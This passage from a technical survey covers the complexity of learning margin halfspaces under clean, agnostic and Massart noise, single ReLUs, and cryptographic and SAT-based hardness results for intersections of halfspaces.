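The perceptron's mistake bound gives a guarantee about new inputs if we run it on fresh examples and stop once the current $w$ has classified $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M+1}{\delta}$ of them correctly in a row, where $M = 1/\gamma^2$. A vector with error above $\varepsilon$ does this with probability at most $\delta/(M+1)$, and the perceptron produces at most $M+1$ vectors, so the final one has error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the required streak is 923 examples, and about 93,000 examples are enough in total. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) point out in *A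 Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that any learner needs on the order of $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples when the dimension is at least $1/\gamma^2$. With clean labels, then, the perceptron is computationally efficient and uses the fewest examples possible, up to the logarithm.

### Noisy labels

Suppose now that no halfspace fits all the labels. The aim is to do nearly as well as the best one, but if "best" ignores the margin, the task is hopeless in general. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) lists hardness results that cover even weak learning, which asks only for an error slightly below 50%. The margin version judges the competitor more strictly than the learner. Let $\text{OPT}_\gamma$ be the smallest margin error of any unit vector $w$, measured on the whole distribution as the probability that $y\,(w \cdot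 x) \le \gamma$. The learner must output a predictor $h$ with

$$\Pr[h(x) \ne y] \le \alpha \cdot \text{OPT}_\gamma + \varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha \ge 1$ is an approximation factor. If the best halfspace puts 2% of the data on the wrong side and another 3% within $\gamma$ of the hyperplane, $\text{OPT}_\gamma$ is 5%, and a learner with $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$ may err on 6%.

The number of examples needed barely changes. For $\alpha = 1$, on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$ examples are necessary and sufficient, according to *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019). Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 examples when $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.1$. Choosing the halfspace with the fewest margin errors on these examples would solve the problem, but finding that halfspace requires a search.

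The perceptron still gives a weak guarantee here. One bad example can reduce $w \cdot w^*$ by as much as 1, which takes $1/\gamma$ good updates to undo. If $N$ of the $T$ mistakes fall on bad examples, the argument above gives $(T-N)\gamma - N \le \sqrt{T}$. For large $T$, the number of mistakes is therefore at most roughly $N/\gamma$, so the perceptron achieves $\alpha$ of about $1/\gamma$ in polynomial time. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 1% of the data bad, it may err on 10%.

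### Searching for a halfspace

The perceptron's analysis also suggests a way to reach $\alpha = 1$. Its final vector is a sum of at most $1/\gamma^2$ signed examples. If it ran only on the examples that $w^*$ classifies with margin $\gamma$, it would find a halfspace that classifies all of them correctly. The learner doesn't know which examples those are, but it can try every list of $1/\gamma^2$ examples and keep the best result. *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan, 2010) describes an algorithm of this kind by Ben-David and Simon, which takes time of order $m^{1/\gamma^2}$, or $10^{400}$ for 10,000 examples and margin 0.1.

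Random projection reduces the search to a space whose dimension does not depend on $d$. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, projecting the data onto a random subspace of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ dimensions, and rescaling, changes the scores of nearly all examples by less than $\gamma/2$. So if some halfspace has margin $\gamma$ on the original data, some halfspace in the subspace has margin $\gamma/2$ on nearly all of the projected data. The learner can then try a fine grid of directions in the subspace. The grid's size is exponential in the number of dimensions, which is why the running time has $1/\gamma^2$ in its exponent.

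Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization*, showed that random starting points do the same job. A uniformly random direction in $d$ dimensions is also a random direction in a random low-dimensional subspace, so with small but not negligible probability it lies close to the projection of $w^*$. Their stronger algorithm guesses scores instead of weights:

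1. Draw $k = \lceil 1/\tau^2 \rceil$ examples, where $\tau$ is an accuracy parameter.
2. Draw a random number between $-1$ and $1$ for each, as a guess at its score under $w^*$.
3. Find the $w$ of length at most 1 whose scores are closest to the guesses in squared error, which is a convex problem.
4. Repeat about $(4/\tau)^k$ times and keep the $w$ with the lowest loss on all the data.

All $k$ guesses land within $\tau/2$ of the true scores with probability at least $(\tau/4)^k$, which explains the number of repetitions. The best vector's loss exceeds the minimum by at most $11\tau L$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss. For the ramp loss of the previous section, $L = 1/\gamma$, so $\tau$ has to be of order $\varepsilon\gamma$ and the exponent is of order $1/(\varepsilon\gamma)^2$. (The paper's abstract prints the exponent as $L/\varepsilon^2$, but the theorem gives $(L/\varepsilon)^2$.)

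Accepting a factor $\alpha = 1 + \nu$ slightly above 1 removes $\varepsilon$ from the exponent of the running time. The 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues improves a vector $w$ in stages. If $w^*$ classifies an example $x$ correctly with margin $\gamma$ but $w$ does not do so with margin $\gamma/2$, then $|(w^* - w) \cdot x| \ge \gamma/2$. If there are many such examples, $w^* - w$ must have a sizeable component along the few directions in which the misclassified points vary most. The algorithm guesses that component from a grid, adds it to $w$ and repeats. It guesses at most about $8/(\nu\gamma^2)$ coordinates in total, so for constant $\nu$ the running time is $2^{\tilde O(1/\gamma^2)}$ times a polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

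A year later, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) gave a simpler method in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*. Their algorithm keeps a list of examples, initially empty, from which a perceptron-like learner computes $w$. It then picks a random example that $w$ misclassifies, or classifies with margin below $0.9\gamma$, and adds it to the list. If $w$ is still worse than $(1+\nu)\,\text{OPT}_\gamma$, then $w^*$ correctly classifies at least a $\nu/2$ fraction of these examples. If every pick is one of those, the list is clean data with a margin, so the learner can make only $O(1/\gamma^2)$ mistakes. Since the algorithm cannot tell when $w$ is good enough, it tosses a coin before each pick to decide whether to stop. Each step goes well with probability at least $\nu/4$, so repeating the whole run $(1/\nu)^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ times makes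 it likely that at least one run succeeds.

The 2019 paper also gives a proper algorithm that takes time $(1/\varepsilon)^{\tilde O(1/(\alpha\gamma)^2)}$, up to a polynomial factor in $d$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the search faster. At $\gamma = 0.1$, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 reduces $1/(\alpha\gamma)^2$ from 100 to 4.

### Limits on proper learners

For constant $\alpha$, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the exponent $1/\gamma^2$ is essentially optimal for proper learners if the randomised version of ETH holds. The proof encodes a choice of $k$ items as a weight vector of length 1, with $1/\sqrt{k}$ in the chosen positions and 0 elsewhere. In the problem of finding $k$ vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other, for example, each pair of vertices $i$ and $j$ without an edge gives an input with $1/\sqrt2$ in positions $i$ and $j$. Its score is $2/\sqrt{2k}$ if both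 vertices are chosen and at most $1/\sqrt{2k}$ otherwise. A threshold between these two values rules out choosing both and leaves a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ on either side.

For 3-SAT the items are the settings of the $n$ variables, so $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. A proper learner that ran in time $2^{(1/\gamma)^{1.99}}$ would therefore solve 3-SAT in time about $2^{n^{0.995}}$. Because the learner is only approximate, the full proof starts from a version in which the formula is either satisfiable or far from satisfiable. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of ETH, showing that 3-SAT can be solved in $2^{o(n)}$ time. The theorem therefore no longer excludes a faster proper learner, though the refutations do not supply one. Two other theorems in the paper use different assumptions. With $\alpha = 1$, no proper learner runs in time $f(1/\gamma)$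 times a polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, for any function $f$, unless the clique problem above has a randomised algorithm whose running time depends on $k$ only through a separate factor. And unless RP = NP, no proper learner runs in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\gamma$, for any constant $\alpha$.

Zhang and colleagues proved a hardness result for a loss with a gentle slope, the ramp with $L = 1$, which goes from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 1. Unless RP = NP, no algorithm running in time polynomial in $d$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of examples can find a vector of length at most 1 whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. They reduce from MAX-2-SAT, here the problem of satisfying as many as possible of $d$ clauses, each an AND of two literals.

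Each variable $z_i$ becomes a vector $x_i$ with one coordinate per clause. The coordinate is $1/\sqrt{d}$ if the clause contains $z_i$, $-1/\sqrt{d}$ if it contains the negation, and 0 otherwise. A further vector $x_0$ has $1/\sqrt{d}$ everywhere. Both $x_i$ and $-x_i$ go into the data, with the loss $\min(0, w \cdot x)$, so the total loss is $-\sum_i |w \cdot x_i|$. For a given choice of signs $s_i = \pm 1$, the best $w$ points along $\sum_i s_i x_i$, and minimising the loss amounts to choosing the signs that make this sum longest. Read $z_i$ as true if $s_i = s_0$ and false otherwise. A satisfied clause then contributes $\pm 3/\sqrt{d}$ to its coordinate and an unsatisfied one $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, so

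$$\Big\|\sum_i s_i x_i\Big\|^2 = 1 + \frac{8 \times (\text{number of satisfied clauses})}{d}.$$

For the two clauses $z_1 \wedge z_2$ and $z_1 \wedge \neg z_2$, the vectors are $x_0 = x_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Their sum is $(3,1)/\sqrt2$, which has squared length 5. This equals $1 + 8 \cdot 1/2$, the value for one satisfied clause, which is the most possible. A last step adds a coordinate that turns $\min(0, \cdot)$ into the ramp.

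The reduction requires a loss accurate to about one part in $nd$, where $n$ is the number of variables. It therefore rules out a polynomial dependence on $1/\varepsilon$ but has little bearing on constant $\varepsilon$, for which the guessing algorithm with $L = 1$ already runs in polynomial time.

### Learning without a halfspace

An improper learner does not have to locate $w^*$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replace the class of halfspaces with a larger class over which empirical risk minimisation is convex. They begin by smoothing the step into a sigmoid, $\phi(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-4La})$, and treat its value as the probability of predicting a positive label. With $L = \frac{1}{4\gamma}\ln\frac{2-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, the smoothed version of any halfspace has an error at most $\varepsilon/2$ above that halfspace's margin error. A polynomial $p$ can approximate the sigmoid closely on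 the interval from $-1$ to $1$, and $p(w \cdot x)$ is a linear function of the products of coordinates of $x$. There are infinitely many such products if the degree is unlimited, but the kernel

$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{1 - \frac12\, x \cdot x'} = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} 2^{-j} (x \cdot x')^j$$

computes the inner product of two such lists, with the products of degree $j$ scaled by $2^{-j/2}$. For two inputs with $x \cdot x' = 0.6$ it gives $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$.

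In this space of products, the predictor $p(w \cdot x)$ with $p(a) = \sum_j \beta_j a^j$ has squared norm at most $\sum_j \beta_j^2\, 2^j$. The learner therefore fits a linear predictor of squared norm at most $B$ by minimising its average absolute error on the 0/1 labels. The best predictor is a weighted sum of the training examples' product lists, so the problem has only $m$ unknowns and involves the data only through kernel values. The problem is convex, and the learner can solve it in time polynomial in $m$.

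The cost comes from the norm. By the margin bound for linear predictors, the number of examples must grow as $B/\varepsilon^2$, and to approximate the sigmoid to accuracy $\varepsilon$ the theorem uses

$$B = 2L^4 + \exp\!\left(7L\ln\frac{2L}{\varepsilon} + 3\right).$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$ this is $(1/\gamma)^{O(1/\gamma)}$. The bound depends on the shape of the smoothed step. When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the Gaussian error function instead of the sigmoid, their bound on $B$ grows as $\exp(L^2)$, which loses the advantage over proper search. Their bound on $B$ is also a worst case. The learner competes with every polynomial of squared norm at most $B$, and if a much smaller $B$ already fits the data well, cross-validation will find it.

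Ignoring constants in the exponents, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Margin | Proper search, $2^{1/\gamma^2}$ | Kernel method, $(1/\gamma)^{1/\gamma}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 34 million | 3,125 |
| 0.1 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 0.05 | $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ | $10^{26}$ |

The table gives only growth rates, and the proven guarantees are far worse. Putting $\gamma = \varepsilon = 0.1$ into the formula for $B$, with accuracy $\varepsilon/2$ for the sigmoid, gives about $10^{128}$, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that their constants are far from tight. The 2020 proper algorithm, with $\nu = 0.1$ and 100 mistakes, has a proven success probability of only about $10^{-162}$ per run. The kernel method also needs far more data than proper search, because its number of examples grows with $B$, while proper search needs on the order of 10,000.

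No learner of any kind is likely to run in time polynomial in $1/\gamma$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this under the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the shortest nonzero vector in an $n$-dimensional lattice, even when it is shorter than every non-parallel vector by a factor of about $n^{1.5}$. Klivans and Sherstov had shown that, under this assumption, no efficient algorithm learns an AND of $k = n^\rho$ halfspaces over $n$ inputs of $\pm1$, for any constant $\rho > 0$, even with clean labels. An efficient noise-tolerant learner for one halfspace would give such an algorithm. Every input that the AND rejects is rejected by at least one of the $k$ halfspaces, so some halfspace rejects at least $1/k$ of these inputs, and it accepts everything that the AND accepts. Either this halfspace or the constant answer "reject" has error at most $1/2 - 1/(2k^2)$. A learner that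 competes with the best halfspace would therefore beat guessing by a small but non-negligible amount, and boosting, which combines many weak predictors into an accurate one, would turn it into an efficient learner for the AND, contradicting the assumption.

The halfspaces in this argument have integer weights of polynomial size and thresholds halfway between integers, so every score is at least $1/2$ away from zero. Dividing by the norms leaves a margin of one over a polynomial in $n$. A running time polynomial in $1/\gamma$ would therefore be polynomial in $n$, contradicting the assumption. There is still a large gap between a running time that is more than polynomial in $1/\gamma$ and one of $(1/\gamma)^{O(1/\gamma)}$, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left open whether the kernel method's dependence on $L$ could improve.

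### Bounded noise

Real label errors may not be chosen by an adversary who sees everything. Under Massart noise, the label of each input $x$ is wrong with probability $\eta(x)$, which can vary arbitrarily with $x$ but never exceeds a ceiling $\eta < 1/2$. The best possible error, opt, is the average of $\eta(x)$. Random classification noise is the special case where $\eta(x) = \eta$ everywhere, and polynomial-time algorithms for it date from the 1990s. Sloan asked in 1988 about efficient learning when $\eta(x)$ varies. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) reports that, until shortly before the paper appeared, no efficient algorithm was known to achieve even 49% error when the ceiling was 1%.

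*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, with error $\eta + \varepsilon$. In the margin case, it outputs a list of vectors, each with a threshold, and labels each input using the first vector that gives it a large enough score. A 2020 algorithm outputs a single halfspace from about $1/(\gamma^4\varepsilon^3)$ examples. Diakonikolas and Zarifis reduced the number to about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$, and *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) independently did the same. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples falls from 80 million to 40,000. With unlimited computation, about 2,000 would be enough if $\eta$ is not close to $1/2$.

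Chandrasekaran and colleagues call their algorithm the Perspectron. It changes the perceptron's update to

$$w \leftarrow w - \lambda\,\big((1-2\eta)\,\text{sign}(w \cdot x) - y\big)\,\frac{x}{|w \cdot x| + \gamma},$$

where $\lambda$ is a step size. Every example pulls $w$ towards its label, with weight $2(1-\eta)$ if $w$ gets it wrong and $2\eta$ if $w$ gets it right, and examples near the current hyperplane pull harder.

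To see why this works, suppose the $\gamma$ in the denominator is left out, and let $g$ be the average of the term that multiplies $-\lambda$. Then $g \cdot w = (1-2\eta) - \mathbb{E}[y\,\text{sign}(w \cdot x)]$, which is twice the amount by which the error of $w$ exceeds $\eta$, so $g \cdot w > 2\varepsilon$ while that error is above $\eta + \varepsilon$. But $g \cdot w^*$ is never positive, because at every input the average label has the same sign as $w^* \cdot x$ and absolute value at least $1 - 2\eta$. A step against $g$ therefore brings $w$ closer to $w^*$.

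Putting $\gamma$ back keeps the length of the update at most $2/\gamma$, and the margin of $w^*$ makes up for the change in weighting. The squared distance from $w$ to $w^*$ then falls by at least $4\lambda\varepsilon - 4\lambda^2/\gamma^2$ per step on average. Setting $\lambda = \varepsilon\gamma^2/2$ makes this bound $\varepsilon^2\gamma^2$. Since the distance starts at 1, some $w$ is good enough within about $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$ steps.

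The guaranteed error can be far above opt. Suppose the noise rate is 30% on a tenth of the inputs and zero elsewhere. Then opt is 3%, but an efficient learner guarantees only 30% plus $\varepsilon$. Statistical query lower bounds indicate that efficient learners can't avoid this gap, and in November 2026 *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) still described $\eta + \varepsilon$ as the limit for efficient learners that use only labels and assume nothing about the inputs' distribution. The kernel method does reach opt $+\ \varepsilon$ here, but its running time is, as usual, exponential in $1/\gamma$.

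Lower bounds for statistical query learners also show that the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the number of examples is necessary. In their 2025 papers, Diakonikolas and Zarifis give the lower bound as $1/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the same bound as $1/(\sqrt{\gamma}\,\varepsilon^2)$. Under either version, the new algorithms may still use more examples than necessary when the margin $\gamma$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$.

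The target may also change while the learner collects data. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) shows that the smallest achievable excess error is then of order $\sqrt{d\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ limits how far the target can drift between examples. With $d = 100$ and $\Delta = 10^{-6}$, that is about 1%. The algorithm that achieves this error does not run in polynomial time.

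### One ReLU

A ReLU outputs a number, so the usual measure is squared error, and the allowed excess $\varepsilon$ plays the role of the margin. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem with weights and inputs of length at most 1 and labels between $-1$ and $1$. With clean labels the problem is again easy, because linear programming can find a $w$ that satisfies $w \cdot x = y$ for every positive label $y$ and $w \cdot x \le 0$ for every zero label. With noisy labels, minimising the squared error is NP-hard, and so is getting within any constant factor of the minimum.

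An algorithm can get within an additive $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in the size of the data. The score-guessing method of Zhang and colleagues has an exponent larger by only a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because the squared error of a ReLU changes at a bounded rate with $w \cdot x$ when the weights, inputs and labels are bounded.

Goel and colleagues also proved that no proper learner can bring the exponent below the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ if approximating the densest subgraph with a given number of vertices takes exponential time. The refutation of ETH makes this assumption false too. The assumption concerns graphs of bounded degree, for which a 3-SAT formula of length proportional to the number of vertices can express the problem, so a $2^{o(n)}$-time algorithm for 3-SAT solves it in subexponential time.

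The improper learner is again faster. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (2016) gives an algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ times a polynomial in $d$. Like the kernel method for halfspaces, it uses polynomials, and a polynomial of degree about $1/\varepsilon$ approximates a ReLU well enough because the ReLU's slope never exceeds 1. Ignoring constants, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the running time includes a factor of $2^{10} \approx 1{,}000$ for the improper learner and $2^{100}$ for the proper learner. For $d = 1{,}000$, these factors are about $d$ and $d^{10}$. The improper learner still runs in time polynomial in $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is as small as $1/\log d$, but known proper learners do not.

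These running times depend on the norm bound. If $w \cdot x$ can grow with the dimension, even an improper learner running in time $g(\varepsilon)$ times a polynomial in $d$, for some function $g$, would give an efficient algorithm for learning sparse parities (parity functions of a few of the input bits) from noisy labels, which researchers believe is impossible. Clean labels are no longer enough for efficient learning once there is a second unit. Goel and colleagues show that, for every constant $k \ge 2$, finding a sum or difference of $k$ ReLUs that fits the data is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

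## Intersections of halfspaces with a margin

An intersection of $k$ halfspaces labels an input positive if it passes all $k$ linear tests, $w_i \cdot x \ge \theta_i$, and negative otherwise. For example, a blood panel might count as normal only when every reading lies within its range, which takes two tests per reading. Two halfspaces are already much harder to learn than one. A positive example gives a linear inequality for each halfspace, but a negative example shows only that at least one of the inequalities fails. If the learner knew which halfspace rejected each negative example, it could find every halfspace separately by linear programming, but with 1,000 negative examples and two halfspaces, there are $2^{1000}$ possible assignments of examples to halfspaces. This difficulty is usually called the credit assignment problem, a name that *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel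 and Servedio, 2026) traces to a 1990 paper by Baum.

On the order of $kd\log k$ examples are enough to learn an intersection of $k$ halfspaces in $d$ dimensions to a constant error rate, so the amount of data is not the obstacle. For 100 halfspaces in 10,000 dimensions, that is on the order of 5 million examples.

Most hardness results for neural networks start from intersections of halfspaces. A two-layer network with $k$ hidden units can compute an intersection of $k$ halfspaces, so a network learner that works for every input distribution would also learn intersections. If the inputs include products of features, an intersection can also check whether a hidden weighted sum avoids a series of intervals, which is how some encryption schemes decrypt.

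After scaling, the inputs have length at most 1 and each $w_i$ has length 1. In *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, Patel and Vempala (2026) say the data have margin $\gamma$ if every negative example fails at least one test by at least $\gamma$. Positive examples may lie anywhere inside the region.

### Decryption as an intersection

Klivans and Sherstov, in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved the first hardness result for intersections that applies to improper learners. They followed the method of Kearns and Valiant, who showed that a class containing every decryption function of a secure cryptosystem has no efficient learner. RSA decryption is too complicated for an intersection of halfspaces to compute, so Klivans and Sherstov used two lattice-based cryptosystems by Oded Regev.

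One of them is based on LWE. The secret key is a vector $s$ of $n$ numbers modulo a prime $p$ between $n^2$ and $2n^2$. The public key is a list of equations $a \cdot s \approx b$, each with a small error in $b$. To encrypt the bit 0, the sender adds up a random subset of the equations and sends the total $(a, b)$. To encrypt a 1, the sender also adds $\lfloor p/2 \rfloor$ to $b$. The recipient computes $b - a \cdot s$ modulo $p$, which is close to 0 if the bit is 0 and close to $p/2$ if it is 1.

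Let $p = 17$ and $s = (3, 5)$, and suppose the public key includes the equations $a = (4,1)$, $b = 1$ and $a = (5,9)$, $b = 10$. The exact values of $a \cdot s$ are 0 and 9 modulo 17, so each equation has an error of 1. Adding the equations gives $a = (9, 10)$, $b = 11$. To encrypt a 1, the sender adds 8 to $b$, which gives 19, or 2 modulo 17. The recipient computes $a \cdot s = 77$, which is 9 modulo 17, and then $2 - 9 = -7$, which is 10 modulo 17. Since 10 is closer to 8 than to 0 or 17, the message is 1.

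Klivans and Sherstov turn this rule into an intersection in four steps.

1. Write the ciphertext in bits. The bit of $a_1$ worth $2^i$ contributes $2^i s_1$ modulo $p$, so for $s_1 = 3$ the five bits have weights 3, 6, 12, 7 and 14. The recipient's calculation becomes an ordinary weighted sum $S$ of bits, with weights that depend on the secret. For the ciphertext above, $S = 2 - (3 + 7) - (10 + 6) = -24$, which is again 10 modulo 17.
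2. List the intervals. In this example $S$ always lies between $-52$ and 16. The values that decrypt to 0 are those near multiples of 17, and they form five intervals: 13 to 16, $-4$ to 3, $-21$ to $-14$, $-38$ to $-31$, and $-52$ to $-48$. The message is 1 exactly when $S$ lies outside all five.
3. Write each condition as a quadratic test. For instance, $S$ lies outside the interval from $-21$ to $-14$ when $(S + 17.5)^2 > 3.5^2$.
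4. Expand the square. $S^2$ is a weighted sum of products of two bits, so if the products are inputs too, each quadratic test is a halfspace.

The example's 15 bits have 105 pairwise products, so decryption is an AND of five halfspaces over 120 inputs. In general there are at most $n\log p$ intervals, and the dimension is about half the square of the number of bits, so $k$ is of order $\sqrt d$. Padding the inputs with useless coordinates raises $d$ without changing $k$, so $k$ can be made equal to $d^\varepsilon$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$.

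Step 4 is essential because, as Klivans and Sherstov show, the decryption function contains parity as a special case, and no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces over the bits alone can compute parity. Supplying the products doesn't weaken the encryption, because anyone who sees a ciphertext can compute them.

As with RSA, an attacker can encrypt random bits with the public key, add the products and run the learner on the results. A predictor that is right even slightly more often than chance breaks the scheme. The errors in the equations can add up to a wrong decryption and mislabel an example, but this is so rare that a sample of polynomial size almost certainly contains no mislabelled examples. Regev proved that such an attack would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that approximates the shortest vector of every $n$-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about $n^{1.5}$.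 If no such algorithm exists, no polynomial-time algorithm learns intersections of $d^\varepsilon$ halfspaces.

*New Lattice Based Cryptographic Constructions* (Regev, 2018; first appeared in 2003) describes the other cryptosystem, which does not need an assumption about quantum algorithms. Its ciphertext is one large integer, and decryption checks whether a secret multiple of that integer lies within 1/4 of a whole number, which again produces alternating intervals. That version relies on the same shortest-vector assumption as the hardness result for a single noisy halfspace.

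In both versions, the halfspaces can again have integer weights of polynomial size, so these assumptions also rule out a running time polynomial in $1/\gamma$.

### Hardness with fewer halfspaces

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, reduced the number of halfspaces needed for hardness from $d^\varepsilon$ to any number that grows faster than $\log d$. They started from random $K$-SAT formulas, in which each clause is an OR of $K$ random literals over $n$ variables. A refutation algorithm must recognise most of these formulas as unsatisfiable without ever rejecting a satisfiable one. The task gets easier as the number of clauses grows, and for $K \ge 4$ the best algorithms at the time needed about $n^{K/2}$ clauses. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that the exponent of $n$ must grow without limit as $K$ grows.

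The reduction treats clauses as inputs and a truth assignment as the unknown rule, which labels each clause true or false. If a formula is satisfiable, some assignment labels all of its clauses true. But a constant predictor does too, so a learner gets no information from this sample. To get both labels, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz join $q$ clauses that share no variables into one long AND.

A fixed assignment satisfies a random bundle of $q$ clauses with probability $(1 - 2^{-K})^q$, which is 1.6 in a million for $K = 3$ and $q = 100$. The reduction labels the original bundles true, then replaces each one, with probability 1/2, by a fresh random bundle labelled false. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, that assignment makes all the original bundles true and almost certainly makes all the fresh ones false, so it fits every label. If the formula is random, the two kinds of bundle have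 the same distribution and the labels are coin flips, which no efficient learner can fit. A learner would therefore refute random formulas. The number of bundles can be any polynomial in $n$, and the assignment must make all the fresh ones false, so $q$ has to grow faster than $\log n$.

A bundle is true when each of its $q$ clauses contains a true literal. With one input bit for each literal in each position, a clause contains a true literal when at least one of its bits for true literals is on. This condition defines a halfspace, so the target is an intersection of $q$ halfspaces, with a margin of at least about $1/d$.

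Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, lowered the threshold to $\log\log d$ and gave a lower bound on the running time for each $k$. His inputs look like Gaussian noise in every direction but one. Along that hidden direction they concentrate in about $4n$ thin parallel slabs, alternately labeled positive and negative, a distribution called "parallel pancakes". Tiegel assumes that approximating short lattice vectors takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$ even on a quantum computer, as it does with all known algorithms. Under this assumption, distinguishing parallel pancakes from Gaussian noise with random labels also takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$.

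One quadratic test can exclude one negative slab, as in Klivans and Sherstov's construction. Tiegel's improvement is to use polynomials of higher degree. A polynomial of degree $2D$ can exclude $D$ negative slabs, so about $2n/D$ tests are enough, but the inputs must then include all products of up to $2D$ coordinates, which raises the dimension to about $n^{2D}$. Rewriting the time bound $2^{\Omega(n)}$ in terms of $k$ and $d$ gives

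$$d^{\,\Omega\left(\frac{k}{\log k + \log\log d}\right)}$$

for $k$ up to order $\sqrt d$. Once $k$ is at least $\log d$, this is $d^{\Omega(k/\log k)}$, and at $k = \sqrt d$ it is $2^{\Omega(\sqrt d)}$. The halfspaces in this construction have a margin of order at least $1/\sqrt{dk\log d}$. If lattice problems turn out to be somewhat easier and take time $2^{n^{1-\delta}}$ for a small constant $\delta$, the argument still rules out polynomial-time learning once $k$ grows faster than $(\log d)^\delta$.

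| Polynomial-time learning is impossible if $k$ is | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $d^\varepsilon$ for a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ | Polynomial-time algorithms cannot approximate short lattice vectors | Klivans and Sherstov |
| Growing faster than $\log d$ | Random $K$-SAT formulas are hard to refute | Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz |
| Growing faster than $\log\log d$ | Approximating short lattice vectors takes exponential time | Tiegel |
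| Growing at all with $d$ | Local pseudorandom generators exist | Earlier work that Tiegel cites |

For $d = 10{,}000$, $\log_2 d$ is about 13 and $\log_2\log_2 d$ is about 3.7, but these results concern growth rates and don't determine how hard the problem is at any particular size.

### Statistical queries and proper learners

For statistical query learners, Klivans and Sherstov proved in 2007 that learning intersections of $\sqrt d$ halfspaces with margin $1/\text{poly}(d)$ takes $2^{\tilde\Omega(\sqrt d)}$ queries or a similarly fine tolerance. Patel and Vempala adapt Tiegel's approach to give a short proof of a similar bound using parity functions. The number of 1s among some chosen bits is odd exactly when it is not 0, not 2, not 4 and so on. Each of these conditions is a quadratic inequality in the bits, so a parity is an intersection of halfspaces when the inputs include products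 of pairs of bits.

A 10,000-dimensional vector can hold 99 bits and all their pairwise products. In this space, each of the $2^{99}$ parities of the bits is an intersection of at most 50 halfspaces. Under uniformly random bits, any two parities agree exactly half the time, so a statistical query, which returns an approximate average, can rule out only a tiny fraction of them. Ignoring constants, a statistical query learner therefore needs either $2^{33}$ queries, about 9 billion, or a tolerance of about $2^{-33}$. Other learners can do much better on this family, because Gaussian elimination recovers a parity from noiseless examples. The evidence of hardness for general learners comes from the lattice results.

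Tiegel also proved that for small $k$, a statistical query learner needs either a tolerance of $d^{-\Omega(k)}$ or exponentially many queries. This bound does not rule out a polynomial-time learner for constant $k$, but it implies that the polynomial's degree must grow with $k$.

Proper learning is hard even for two halfspaces. One hardness result is Blum and Rivest's theorem on fitting a three-unit network. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) credits Khot and Saket with showing that even weak learning is hard. If the output must be an intersection of a constant number of halfspaces, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, even when two halfspaces fit the data perfectly. According to *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a margin assumption does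 not remove this hardness. The 2017 paper also notes that nobody had proved NP-hardness for learners that may output thresholds of polynomials. Klivans and Servedio's algorithm for data with a margin outputs a predictor of this kind.

### Algorithms before 2026

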